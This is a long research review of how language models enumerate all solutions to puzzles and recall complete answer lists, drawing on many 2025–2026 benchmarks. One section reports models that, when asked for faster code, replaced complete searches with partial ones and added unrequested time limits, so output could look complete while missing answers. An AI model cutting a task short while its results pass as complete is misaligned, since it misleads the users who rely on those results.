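Writing out the sum of one subset takes about a dozen tokens, so checking all 1,023 subsets in the puzzle would use roughly 12,000. MuSoBench limits a response to 20,480 tokens, which normally covers the reasoning as well as the answer. Each extra number doubles the work, and twenty numbers have more than a million subsets.

Searching in a sensible order avoids most of this work. In the puzzle, only 64 non-empty subsets have a total of 62 or less. A model that adds numbers from smallest to largest, and abandons a combination once it goes over 62, considers few combinations beyond those 64. But every decision to abandon a branch has to be right. For example, wrongly giving up on combinations that start with 8 and 14 would lose two of the five solutions.

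The list can also be too long to fit in a response. By a rough count, one timetable in MuSoBench's table format takes 60 to 100 tokens, so a response has room for 200 to 340 of them if it includes no reasoning. If the difficulty levels continue in steps of 50 solutions, the tenth has problems with more than 450, which no model could have listed within the limit.

A model also has to compare each new solution with all the earlier ones to avoid repeats, and track which branches it has explored to determine when the list is complete. A program keeps this information in variables, but a model working in text has to recover it from what it has already written, which gets longer with every solution.

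Small error rates add up over a long list. Suppose a problem has 100 solutions and the model finds each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. Expected recall is 99%, but the probability that the list is complete is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the list to be complete nine times in ten, the probability per solution would have to be about 0.999. In practice, misses tend to come in groups, because one wrongly abandoned branch can contain many solutions. For the same average recall, this grouping makes complete lists more common, but the incomplete ones lack more solutions on average.

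Tests on puzzles with a single solution show that searching in text is still expensive. In October 2026, *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model from Anthropic, on 50 very hard Sudokus. The model solved 54% of them, writing an average of 50,794 tokens per puzzle at a cost of about a dollar each. On 14 of the 50, it reached its output limit. Progress has been fast, since three leading models from the previous spring had solved none of the 200 puzzles they tried. But someone who wants every solution to a puzzle has to pay for the search to continue after the model finds the first one.

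### Do models give up early?

The evidence on whether models quit while they still have room is mixed. *TopoBench* (2026) analysed 900 attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 at hard spatial puzzles, 464 of which ended with the model giving up. The abandoned attempts averaged 42,425 tokens, against 21,801 for the correct ones, and none was shorter than 22,000. This model therefore rarely gave up after a short attempt, but the comparison doesn't prove that the length limit made it give up, because harder puzzles lead to both longer attempts and more failures.

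*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found the opposite pattern in earlier reasoning models. As puzzles got harder, the models wrote more reasoning up to a point and then wrote less, even though most were far below their length limits. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) disputes what this means. One puzzle takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves at size N, and most models failed before size 9, which needs 511 moves. The *Comment* argues that the models had the method, since they could write a short program that generates the moves, but stopped before listing them all. Neither paper tested that explanation directly, and the models are old.

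One possible reconciliation is that tasks differ in how clear they make it that work remains. A model that has no solution to a one-solution puzzle has plainly not finished, but when a task asks for every solution, any list with a few correct entries can pass for a finished answer. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) similarly argues that without a fixed order for going through the possibilities, a model cannot tell whether its list is complete, so it will miss items even with unlimited space. The paper proposes using an outer program that works through the possibilities and calls the model for one small part at a time.

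### Listing is hard even without a search

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, removed the need to search by showing models 15 English words and asking for every word that fit a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". In a separate test, they asked the same models about one word at a time. The models answered without writing any reasoning first.

The models were much better at judging words one at a time than at listing the ones that fit. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.48 for lists and from 0.60 to 0.77 for single judgments. With whole numbers and rules such as "is even", single judgments scored 0.94 to 1.00 and lists scored 0.66 to 0.79. Every candidate was in the prompt, so the models didn't have to generate any.

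Stopping early explains only part of this gap. In one version, the model had to mark every word on the list as fitting or not, so it did not have to decide when to stop. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.40 to 0.53, still far below its 0.76 for single judgments. The smaller models gained less. In the ordinary lists, 42% of what the smallest model wrote was not among the words it had been shown.

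Chen and colleagues also tested whether post-training causes the problem by teaching models to be brief. They gave the base and assistant versions of Qwen2.5-7B the same prompt, and both scored 0.38. The base model wrote too many words, 8.5 on average where about 4.9 were correct. A learned preference for short answers therefore doesn't explain the problem, at least at this size, though it may still matter for other models and tasks.

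Reasoning made a large difference to scores on lists. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 on lists and 0.93 on single words. With a low reasoning setting, its score on lists rose to 0.98, the same as for single words. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 0.88 to 0.96. Reasoning probably helps because it gives the model space to apply the rule to each word in turn before it writes the list.

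This explains the benefit of long chains on MuSoBench without invoking rigidity. Chains let a model work through the candidates, which is easy in a short chain when there are fifteen words to check, and they help least when there are too many candidates, such as hundreds of timetables.

Language models also find it easier to check an answer than to construct one in *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested 14 models on answer set programming, a way of describing a problem as logical rules. One set of rules can have several valid solutions, called answer sets. The models did fairly well at deciding whether a proposed answer set was valid, but struggled to produce one. Among models of similar size, those that wrote longer chains of thought did better. The benchmark requires only one answer set, so it doesn't measure how many a model could find.

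### How a model could tell that its list is complete

A reviewer can find a wrong entry by checking what is on the list, but finding a missing one requires producing a new entry, which is the task the model has just failed. Chen and colleagues took complete lists of words with a given meaning, either added two wrong words or removed two right ones, and asked models to repair the lists. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words, but recovered only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The 72-billion-parameter model recovered 38%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported words for each list that was already complete.

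Because word meanings are fuzzy, the test was repeated with GPT-5.1 on the 15-word lists, where every candidate was visible and the rule was exact. The model restored 64% of the missing words, but it also tried to add words to 54% of the lists that were already complete. The 9-point difference could be due to chance. For wrong words, the corresponding difference was 30 points.

This explains much of what happened when MuSoBench asked models to recheck their work. Rechecking a list tends to produce deletions and rarely turns up missing solutions. People face the same problem. If someone tests every subset on the list and a hundred others, any untested subset could still be a solution. To be sure a list is complete, one needs a search that rules out all other candidates or a reliable count of the solutions.

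Sometimes a formula gives the count without a search. For example, if someone arranges 4 of 14 items in a row with item 8 directly before item 10, the pair can begin in three positions and there are 12 × 11 ways to fill the other two places, which gives 3 × 12 × 11 = 396 arrangements. Comparing a list of 50 with that number would show that the list is unfinished. MuSoBench's prompt requires a total at the end of the list, but only of the solutions the model has shown.

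*CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on generated counting problems with exact answers. Accuracy fell as the problems gained items, constraints or steps. GPT-5.5, among the best models in the test, answered 93% of one sample of 300 problems correctly. Responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model and may have lowered accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also examined 208 of GPT-5.5's wrong answers by hand. One recurring mistake was to count only one order within a group of items that had to stay together, although three items, for example, can be arranged in six orders. A model that used such a count to decide when its list was complete would, in the three-item case, stop after a sixth of the solutions.

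### Handing the search to a program

A model can write a program to list the answers to a puzzle such as subset sum, because the rule is easy to state in code. Chen and colleagues tried a simple version of this with the 15-word lists, asking the model for a short Python function that accepts or rejects a word and then running it on all 15. Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00 this way, compared with 0.26, 0.41 and 0.48 when they wrote the lists themselves. So even the smallest model could express the rule almost perfectly, though it did badly at listing the words that satisfy it.

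This task was easy because the prompt included the rule and all the candidates. For subset sums, the program would also have to generate the candidates, which takes only a few more lines. Real timetables are harder because someone first has to turn messy requirements into exact rules. The method doesn't work when no exact rule exists, as when listing synonyms.

For larger problems, trying every candidate takes too long even for a program, so people use a solver. A solver is a general-purpose program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints, skipping large groups of candidates that cannot work. Getting every solution is straightforward in principle. Each time the solver returns one, the user adds a constraint that rules it out and runs the solver again. The list is complete when the solver proves that no values satisfy the constraints.

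The last step, proving that no solution remains, is hard for models working without tools. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 329 problems and asked for one solution or a statement that none exists. About 31% of the problems had no solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extended reasoning, recognised only 17% of these.

Pati and colleagues then let the models run Python with solvers installed, for up to eight rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on all the problems rose from 18.5% to 70.5%, and GPT-5.5's rose from 66.9% to 80.9%, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse with tools. Cutting the limit to four rounds lowered some models' scores by up to 37 points. The researchers had kept only problems that at least one leading model failed, which lowers the scores without tools.

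A program that a model writes can be incomplete too. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had three models write programs for 100 types of scheduling, packing and similar problems, and ran them on 4,577 cases. GPT-5.3-Codex's programs solved 63% of the cases when they did their own searching in plain Python, and 70% when they used Python to describe the problem to a solver called OR-Tools. Of the solutions these programs returned, 19% were wrong with plain Python and 11% with the solver.

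Asking for faster programs typically increased speed by only 3% to 12%, and on some problems the share of correct solutions fell sharply. Some of the plain Python programs replaced a complete search with one that looked at only part of the possibilities. The researchers also had to forbid the models to put time limits in their code, because the models often added them without being asked, and a time limit cuts a search short without warning.

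Wang, Song and colleagues asked for one solution per case, so an incomplete search usually showed up as a failure or a worse result. The same shortcut would be harder to notice in a program meant to list every solution, because the output would look like a full list and every entry would be correct. Someone who uses a model this way should check that the program searches every possibility and test it on small cases where the number of solutions is known.

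### No test of current models on complete puzzle lists

No published study appears to measure how completely the leading models of 2026 list the solutions to a puzzle that needs a search. In one of the closest tests, Wang, Insulla and Montanari gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash puzzles with three to eight solutions, but asked for one solution each time. *MathConstraint* and the Sudoku tests also require only one. *ListQA* (2026) and *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) require complete answers from recent models, but those answers are facts to recall. No experiment seems to have had a model write a program to list every solution to problems like those in MuSoBench.

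Qwen3-8B's 10% and 21% are therefore a poor guide to current models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 list words well with a little reasoning, so a leading model with a long chain of thought can probably find all five subsets in the puzzle. Problems with hundreds of solutions are harder, because the list alone can fill a response and a few mistakes are enough to leave it incomplete. MuSoBench already has problems at a range of sizes, so running current models on it, with and without a code tool, would be an easy way to test how complete their lists are.

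## Recalling and finding every answer to a factual question

A subset-sum puzzle states everything a model needs, so a long enough search will find every solution. But a model can't work out the name of a clinical trial or the winner of a film award by reasoning alone. It has to remember such facts or find them in documents. Factual lists are also usually short, so a model seldom runs out of room to write them, as it can when listing hundreds of timetables.

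### One account remembered, the other left out

*Blind Men and the Elephant* contains 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. To find disagreements about rare facts, the researchers searched web pages that a standard quality filter for training data rejects. They kept a question only if independent, authoritative sources supported both answers. The models had no documents or search tools and were prompted to state every value they remembered if reputable sources disagreed.

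A response counts as complete recall if it contains both accounts and nothing wrong, partial recall if it contains one account and nothing wrong, and failed recall if it contains neither account or includes a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the responses and agreed with human graders on 90% to 93% of those the humans checked.

| Model | Complete recall | Partial recall | Failed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
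| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |

These models were among the strongest of the 32 tested. They almost always recalled something about the fact but left out one of the two accounts about half the time. The ranking of the top three means little, because the 1,094 questions come from only 402 underlying disagreements.

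Partial recall is not always a fault, because the two accounts usually can't both be true, unlike the five subsets in the puzzle. Models that gave both of Mother Teresa's dates typically explained that she was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th. A model that answers "26 August" is therefore right, but it gets the same grade as one that gives only the wrong date. This grading is better suited to a historian who wants to know what the sources say than to someone filling in a quiz.

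Some models recalled both accounts more often with reasoning set to high than with it off (or low, for models that don't allow it to be turned off). Complete recall rose by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13 for gpt-oss-120b. A model's weights are the same in both settings, so GPT-5.6 Sol had both accounts stored for at least 14% of the questions but didn't report both when it reasoned less.

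The two smallest Qwen3.5 models scored slightly lower with reasoning, by 0.64 and 0.37 points, or about seven and four questions. Without reasoning, the 2-billion-parameter model gave 1818 as Frederick Douglass's birth year and mentioned that some sources say 1817, but with reasoning it wrote that biographies and official records consistently confirm 1818. The researchers conclude that reasoning can suppress the less familiar answer in small models. The examples show that this can happen, but the evidence for a general effect is weak because the losses are small and changing only the temperature moved other models' scores by up to 0.46 points.

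How often an account appears in text seems to matter more. The researchers counted the documents supporting each account in a public web corpus, as a stand-in for undisclosed training data. When the rarer account had one standard deviation more support, complete recall was 15 points higher and partial recall 15 points lower. When the more common account had more support, models failed outright less often but gave partial answers more often. So wide coverage of the more common account helps a model know the fact, while coverage of the rarer one helps it give a complete answer. These are correlations, but they fit what pretraining rewards.

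### Longer lists and more detailed ones

*ListQA* has 9,045 questions, each with 3 to 10 answers from a Wikipedia table, such as the Bruno Mars songs that were nominated for a choreography award. The scoring program pairs each item in the model's list with the closest item in the reference list. Another model grades each pair, and the results give an F1 score. GPT-5.4 scored highest among models answering without reasoning, at 36.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which always reasons, scored 60.7%.

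Models scored only 1 to 3 points higher on questions with exactly three answers than on those with four or more, and scores stayed fairly level from four answers to eight. If long lists were hard because models stop listing too early or lose their place, scores should have fallen steadily as the number of answers grew.

The result may not hold for lists of a hundred items, because the lists tested had only 3 to 10. The prompt also told models this range, which helps them decide when to stop. F1 gives credit for each correct item, so the score can stay almost the same as lists get longer, even if complete answers become much rarer.

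Asking for details about each item lowered scores far more. One question asks which awards nominated *John Wick: Chapter 4* for its stunts, who the recipient was, and what the result was. GPT-5.4 scored 44.5% on plain lists and 24.9% on lists with details like these. Much of that drop comes from the scoring, because an item counts only if every part of it is right. The same paper also reports a looser score that counts each name and each detail separately, wherever it appears in the response. On that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.1% on detailed lists and 38.9% on plain ones, although its F1 was 22.4% on detailed lists and 43.0% on plain ones. Details such as "won" or a year are easier to get right by luck, so the looser score probably overstates performance on the detailed lists. Still, models seem able to recall many of the separate facts but fail to get all of them right for the same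 item.

The researchers then gave models the Wikipedia page that contained the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 34.6% to 84.7%, and Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model from Google, rose from 16.0% to 80.5%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between plain and detailed lists shrank to about 3 points. Reasoning without the page had added only 3.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6, with a small reasoning budget, and 2.7 for Gemma. The models therefore missed most of the items because they couldn't recall them, and had less trouble writing them up as a list.

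### Leaving out answers that are in plain view

Models also leave out correct answers that are listed in the question, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. *SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about human genes. Some questions had several correct options, such as those asking for all of a gene's related proteins, its synonyms, or the tissues where it is active. The options models picked were mostly right, but they left out others that were also right, so precision was almost always higher than recall.

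Huang and colleagues also found that models' F1 scores correlated more strongly with recall (0.96 to 0.97) than with precision (0.69 to 0.86), so the models differed mainly in how much they left out. Length probably doesn't explain the omissions, since ticking one more option takes only a token or two. The models behaved as if they required high confidence before choosing an option, which makes sense if a wrong choice is worse than an omission. The test doesn't show whether a model that omitted an option thought it was false or was unsure.

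*SATA-BENCH* (2025) uses "select all that apply" questions, each with more than one correct option. The questions range from specialist knowledge to reading comprehension, and people checked each one for clarity. A model that selects only its top choice could get full marks on an ordinary multiple-choice test, but here its answer is always incomplete. The wrong options mostly differ in meaning from the right ones, so confusion between near-identical options should explain few omissions. Because no question has a single correct option, the benchmark can't detect a model that habitually adds a second option whether or not it is right.

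Asking a model about each option separately, as Chen and colleagues did with words, would show whether it accepts correct options that it had left out.

### How a model produces the next item

To list three American cities, a model has to recall cities and avoid repeating itself. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, looked inside two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, to see how they do both. They prompted the models to name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor.

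One possibility was that the model first works out which answers it has already given and then looks up a different one. Yan and Jia found a simpler process:

1. In the middle layers, attention copies information about the subject (the country, artist or actor) to the position where the next word will appear.
2. The feed-forward layers, which process each position on its own, then raise the scores of all three answers, including any the model has already written.
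3. In the late layers, from about layer 28, attention to the earlier answers pushes their scores back down, and the feed-forward layers strengthen the effect.
4. An answer that the model hasn't yet written is left with the highest score.

Researchers saw these steps by converting each layer's output into scores for words. They also scrambled the model's internal record of the subject or of the earlier answers, then restored parts of it. Restoring the right parts changed the probability of the next answer by about 0.55 or more at the peak, so the model relies on both.

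Yan and Jia describe the first stage as promoting "all possible answers", but they tracked only the three that the model went on to give. Their results don't show whether a fourth city that the model never outputs also gains a higher score. They also kept only the cases where all three answers were correct, which for Llama meant 122 of 168 countries but only 261 of 2,077 artists. Every list had three items, so they can't explain why a model stops listing answers.

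Still, the mechanism suggests how a model could omit answers. After the model suppresses the answers it has given, the next answer must score higher than anything else the model could write, including text that ends the list. An answer that the training data rarely mentions may never score high enough. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but it would explain why complete recall in *Blind Men and the Elephant* depended so much on how often the rarer account appears.

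### When the model can search

Search tools should help when a model lacks knowledge, and *ListQA* shows how much the right page helps, but the model first has to find all the right pages. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DEEPAMBIGQA*, used a program to generate 3,600 questions from the structured database behind Wikipedia, with about nine or ten answers each on average. Half the questions contain a name that belongs to several things. For example, "Which films were directed by one of the cast members of City of God?" has one set of answers for the 2002 film and another for a 2011 film of the same name.

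The models could search a copy of Wikipedia. On questions with unambiguous names, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.71, and 21% of its answers matched the full set exactly. On ambiguous questions, precision was 0.91, but recall fell to 0.48 and exact matches to 13%.

Some of this is open to dispute. Someone who asks about *City of God* almost certainly means one film, so asking which one they mean might be better than covering both. The reference answers also contain errors. Human checkers found about 92% of the entries for unambiguous questions correct. If errors fell at random, fewer than half of the nine-item reference sets would be entirely right, and a correct answer could not exactly match the rest. Errors probably cluster in a few questions, so more sets than that can be matched exactly, but the recall figures are still more reliable than the exact-match figures.

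Ji and colleagues also separated two reasons that a model misses an answer. Either the answer never appeared in the documents the model retrieved, or it appeared but the model didn't report it. For GPT-5, 71% of failures involved the first problem and 12% the second, and one response could involve both. Weaker models left out more of the answers they had retrieved, and the figure for this second problem was above 30% for the smallest Qwen model.

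The results of two attempted fixes match this breakdown. Prompting GPT-5 to spell out the possible meanings of a name before searching raised its recall on ambiguous questions by 0.13. Having it pick out the relevant passages from what it had retrieved raised recall on unambiguous questions by only about 0.02. A third attempt, letting models query the database directly, made results much worse because the models often wrote faulty queries.

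Retrieval failures can come from the model or the search engine. All the models used the same fairly basic search engine, but their recall on unambiguous questions ranged from 0.33 to 0.71. Much of the difference must come from what each model searched for, what it already knew, and how long it kept searching.

### Losing answers after finding them

The 12% may understate the second problem, because a model that retrieves little has little it can lose. *MONACO* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,315 questions that people wrote for imagined users such as a history professor or an amateur chef. Answering one requires 43 Wikipedia pages on average, and finding which Nobel Prize category has the fewest Asian-born recipients requires 871.

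Without documents, the best of 15 models, OpenAI's o3, had an F1 of 61.2% and answered 38.7% of the questions perfectly. All the models had low recall. Wolfson and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B all the necessary evidence in the prompt, so the models didn't need to search, but both scored only 59%. Giving models the results of a simple keyword search instead lowered scores by more than 12 points, so an incomplete set of documents can be worse than none.

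Both models that received the full evidence are old, and many of the questions also require counting or comparing, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model overlooked a fact. But the contrast with *ListQA*, where a single page was enough for scores above 80%, suggests that models miss more facts when these are spread over dozens of documents. An omission also may not show in the final answer. If a model overlooks ten laureates while working out which category has the fewest, it still names a single category, so the answer looks complete.

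### Deciding when a search is finished

Research agents, which run many searches and read many pages before answering, find it harder to decide when to stop than puzzle solvers do. An agent's last few searches may turn up nothing new even though answers remain, whereas a puzzle solver can prove that no solutions are left. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 900 prompts, most of which require a full set of answers. One requires listing every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%.

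The researchers sorted responses by how the agent's list compared with the correct one: identical, entirely wrong, incomplete, or complete but with extra wrong answers. Some agents stopped too early, while others hedged by adding doubtful answers to make sure they included the right ones. Hedging improves recall but leaves the user to work out which answers are correct. Google's Gemini Deep Research agent became steadily more accurate when the researchers let it make more attempts at each prompt, so it was capable of finding some of the answers it had missed.

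Many of these prompts specify a source, such as World Bank data for 2023. This keeps the reference answers stable, but it also makes it easier to tell when to stop, because an agent that finds the table has finished once it has filtered every row. An agent asked for every mRNA vaccine trial that began in a given year has no such table to check against.

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 200 questions, based on real users' requests, that require them to fill in whole tables. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) later compared six systems on these questions, some with one agent and some with several working together. For all six, between 57% and 59% of rows were right, so adding agents made little difference to accuracy. The best system reached an F1 of 76.9% on single table entries but only 59.7% on whole rows, the same all-or-nothing penalty as in *ListQA*.

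A low score on a table can mean that the agent missed some entities or that it found them and got their details wrong. *Table-as-Search* (2026) adds a score for the column of entities alone, which distinguishes the two cases. The distinction matters because users can check a founding date more easily than they can spot a missing company.

### Too few possible diagnoses

Doctors work from a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain what they know so far, and shorten it as results come in. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports on a test of how well models do this, which Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026. They gave 21 models 29 written patient cases, three times each, and scored five areas of clinical reasoning. The models were generally good at naming the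 final diagnosis but much weaker at the differential. Models built for reasoning did only slightly better. Succi and colleagues say the models settle too early on single answers.

Small differences between models would be unreliable with 29 cases, but the weakness appeared in models from several developers. A correct final diagnosis doesn't make up for it, because by the end of a written case the text usually contains the results of the right tests. A model can then name the disease without having considered it when a doctor would have to choose the tests.

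Some of the behaviour is easy to change. Maximin Lange of King's College London and colleagues designed a framework that pushes models to express doubt and ask for missing information. In tests on written cases, one model's rate of asking a suitable clarifying question rose from less than 8% to 97%, and another's rose from zero to about 74%. Listing more possible diagnoses is a different skill, though, and those figures don't show whether the models did that too.

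## Which of several correct answers a model gives

People who work on the same problem separately often reach different correct answers. Wang and colleagues at Stanford tested whether language models do the same. They made 270 small puzzles, each with three to eight solutions, and gave them to 521 people in the United States and three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received every puzzle 100 times, in separate requests that asked for one answer.

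### People and models on the same puzzles

The main comparison covers 100 of the puzzles, 20 of each of five kinds. In the arithmetic puzzles, the solver makes 24 from four numbers, and in the mazes, the solver finds a shortest path. In the rooks puzzles, the solver places pieces on a small board so that no two share a row or column. In Minesweeper, the solver picks one cell that the clues prove is safe (or mined), and in Sudoku, one cell where a given digit can legally go.

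For this part, 104 people attempted every puzzle once and solved 90.5% of them, while the models were right at least 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues kept only the correct answers and measured their spread with normalized entropy, which is 0 when the same solution is always given and 1 when the answers are spread evenly across solutions.

| Puzzle | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
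|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Maze | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Rooks | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Minesweeper | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Sudoku | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

People gave more varied answers than the models on every kind of puzzle. On Sudoku, people chose almost evenly among the legal cells, while GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always chose the same one. On a puzzle with five solutions, an entropy of 0.02 means that about one answer in 200 differs from the default. The gap between people and models was much smaller on arithmetic, where Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers were almost as varied as people's.

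People probably vary less on arithmetic and mazes because some solutions are easier to see. Both people and all three models favoured calculations that combine the four numbers in two pairs, and paths with few turns. On the rooks puzzles, the models favoured placements built from cells that appear in many of the valid solutions, but people did not. Features like these predicted people's choices well on new arithmetic puzzles and mazes, but predicted the models' choices only on mazes.

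The models' answers were also closer to one another's than to people's. Total variation distance, the share of one set of answers that would have to change to match another, averaged 0.32 to 0.38 between two models and 0.45 to 0.54 between a model and people. Two models had the same most common solution on 54% to 68% of the puzzles, whereas each model shared people's most common solution on 43%. The 43% is low partly because people's answers were often spread so evenly that chance largely determined which solution was most common.

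The other 417 people and the same models solved puzzles that the researchers had altered without changing the solutions. In one test, a gold outline marked half of the correct cells on a Sudoku or Minesweeper board and an equal number of wrong cells. Nobody told the solvers which outlined cells were correct. The researchers outlined each half in turn, so if the outline had no effect, 50% of the correct answers would be in outlined cells. The actual share was 73% for people and about 99% or more for each model.

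A model may reasonably take an outline as a hint, which makes that result hard to interpret. Flipping the board is a cleaner test because it adds no information. A solver guided only by the clues should choose the same mix of solutions as before, once the answers are translated back to the original cells. People's answers moved by an average distance of 0.21, with a statistically detectable change in only 6 of 30 comparisons. The answers moved by 0.68 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.92 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a detectable change in 28 of 30 comparisons for each model. Reversing the order of the numbers in an arithmetic puzzle had a much smaller effect, with detectable changes on two to five of ten puzzles, depending on the model.

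Wang and colleagues tried telling the models to act as a human participant and raising their reasoning effort from low to medium, but neither change made them consistently more like people. On average, neither moved a model's distance from people by more than 0.02, and the direction varied. The entropy of the models' answers mostly fell slightly. Every prompt given to the models asked for the first correct answer that came to mind, so the study shows what they do by default. They might spread their answers more if the prompt asked them to.

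### One crowd, or one solver asked many times

As in *NoveltyBench*, the human figures come from many people, while each model's figures come from running that model many times. Some of the variety in the human answers comes from differences in people's habits, which have no equivalent in repeated runs of one model.

The Stanford data suggest that habits affect which answer people give. When people solved two puzzles in a row, their answers to the first and second were statistically related in 19 of 20 tests, even though half of the pairs were unrelated puzzles. For the models, the number was between 3 and 11. People's answers would be related in this way if each person tended to start, say, in a particular corner of the board. But a first puzzle can also influence the next answer directly, so the result doesn't prove that habits are the cause.

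Models' answers also vary less than people's in studies that use models as stand-ins for survey respondents. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini repeatedly answered questions in the role of the same described person. The variance of its answers was 12% of the variance left among real people after accounting for the description. The share ranged from 4.5% for a question on life satisfaction to 31.5% for one on loyalty to leaders. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compared how people and a model interpret "only" and "even". The model gave the highest possible rating on every "only" trial. The paper concludes that repeated runs show noise around one fixed judgment, whereas people interpret the words differently from one another.

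It is fairer to compare many models with many people, as Parikh (2026) did in *The One-Word Census*. Parikh sent simple requests such as "Name a tree" eight times each to 105 models. Psychologists had asked people to name examples of some of the same categories, and the full distribution of their answers was available for 14 categories. Parikh counted each model's most frequent answer and each person's first answer. The top answer accounted for 75% of the models' answers and 34% of the people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

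Even with one vote per solver, the models' answers varied much less than the people's. The comparison is still imperfect, because the people were American undergraduates around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, and many of the models are related models from the same few developers. Naming a tree also involves no problem-solving.

The census shows that models from different developers share many defaults. Across all 105 models, "oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. Models that avoided the top answer mostly gave the same second choice. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. How common a word is in ordinary text doesn't explain which answers were most popular. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" but came up in 4 of 828 answers, and only 14 categories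 had a top answer that was also the most common word among the answers given. Reasoning seems to make answers more conventional. When Parikh turned it off in 25 models that allow this, 22 gave the usual answers less often.

The Stanford study compared a crowd of people with repeated runs of a model, so its result predicts a large loss of variety if a thousand people ask the same model instead of solving a problem themselves. The result is weaker evidence that models reason differently from people, because nobody in the study solved the same puzzle a hundred times.

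### Whether the other solutions are lost

A model that keeps giving one solution may be unable to produce the others, or may produce them only rarely. If it is unable, a better prompt would not help much. Hou and Tang, at the University of Helsinki, designed an experiment to distinguish these cases, using puzzles for which they knew every solution.

A small puzzle in the same style shows how it works. Ana, Ben and Cara will each give a talk in slot 1, 2 or 3, one talk per slot. Ben can't have slot 3 and Cara can't have slot 2. Three schedules fit:

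| Schedule | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Hou and Tang made 72 abstract puzzles that work the same way, with five items, five values and a list of facts such as "E1 is not in V2". Each has two, four or six solutions. They also took 48 puzzles in everyday language from ZebraLogic, a public set of logic-grid problems about who lives in which house, and removed clues until each had two to four solutions. They gave every puzzle 32 times to six open-weight models from four developers, ranging from the very small Qwen3-1.7B to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and stated in the prompt that any arrangement satisfying the facts was acceptable.

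All six models had a strong default answer. On puzzles with six solutions, the default's share was 28 to 47 percentage points above the 26% expected if a model chose evenly among them. On puzzles with two solutions, the default's share was 78% to 88% for the four models that Hou and Tang tested first, compared with about 57% expected for the more frequent answer under even choice.

Different models also often had the same default. Depending on the pair, two models shared a default on 63% to 91% of the abstract puzzles and 66% to 95% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, compared with about 30% and 39% if one of the two had chosen at random. The two gpt-oss models, which come from the same developer, agreed most often on both sets. But OLMo-3.1-32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's Gemma 4 also agreed on 83% of the abstract puzzles.

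Hou and Tang tested whether a model could still produce the other solutions by adding facts that ruled out all but one. They call the result cued recoverability. In the talks puzzle, suppose a model almost always gives schedule Q. Adding "Ana is in slot 3" leaves only R, though the model still has to work out where Ben and Cara go. If it could no longer produce R, it should fail or return a schedule that breaks a rule.

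The models almost never failed to produce a solution when cued. On the six-solution abstract puzzles, some solutions appeared in only 4% to 10% of ordinary requests, yet the three models that Hou and Tang studied most closely produced them 95% to 100% of the time when cued. Two models added later, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma 4, each succeeded on all 2,304 of their cued requests. When cued on ZebraLogic, the models found other solutions about as reliably as their defaults, with differences of less than 4 percentage points. The models were therefore able to produce the solutions they rarely gave in ordinary requests.

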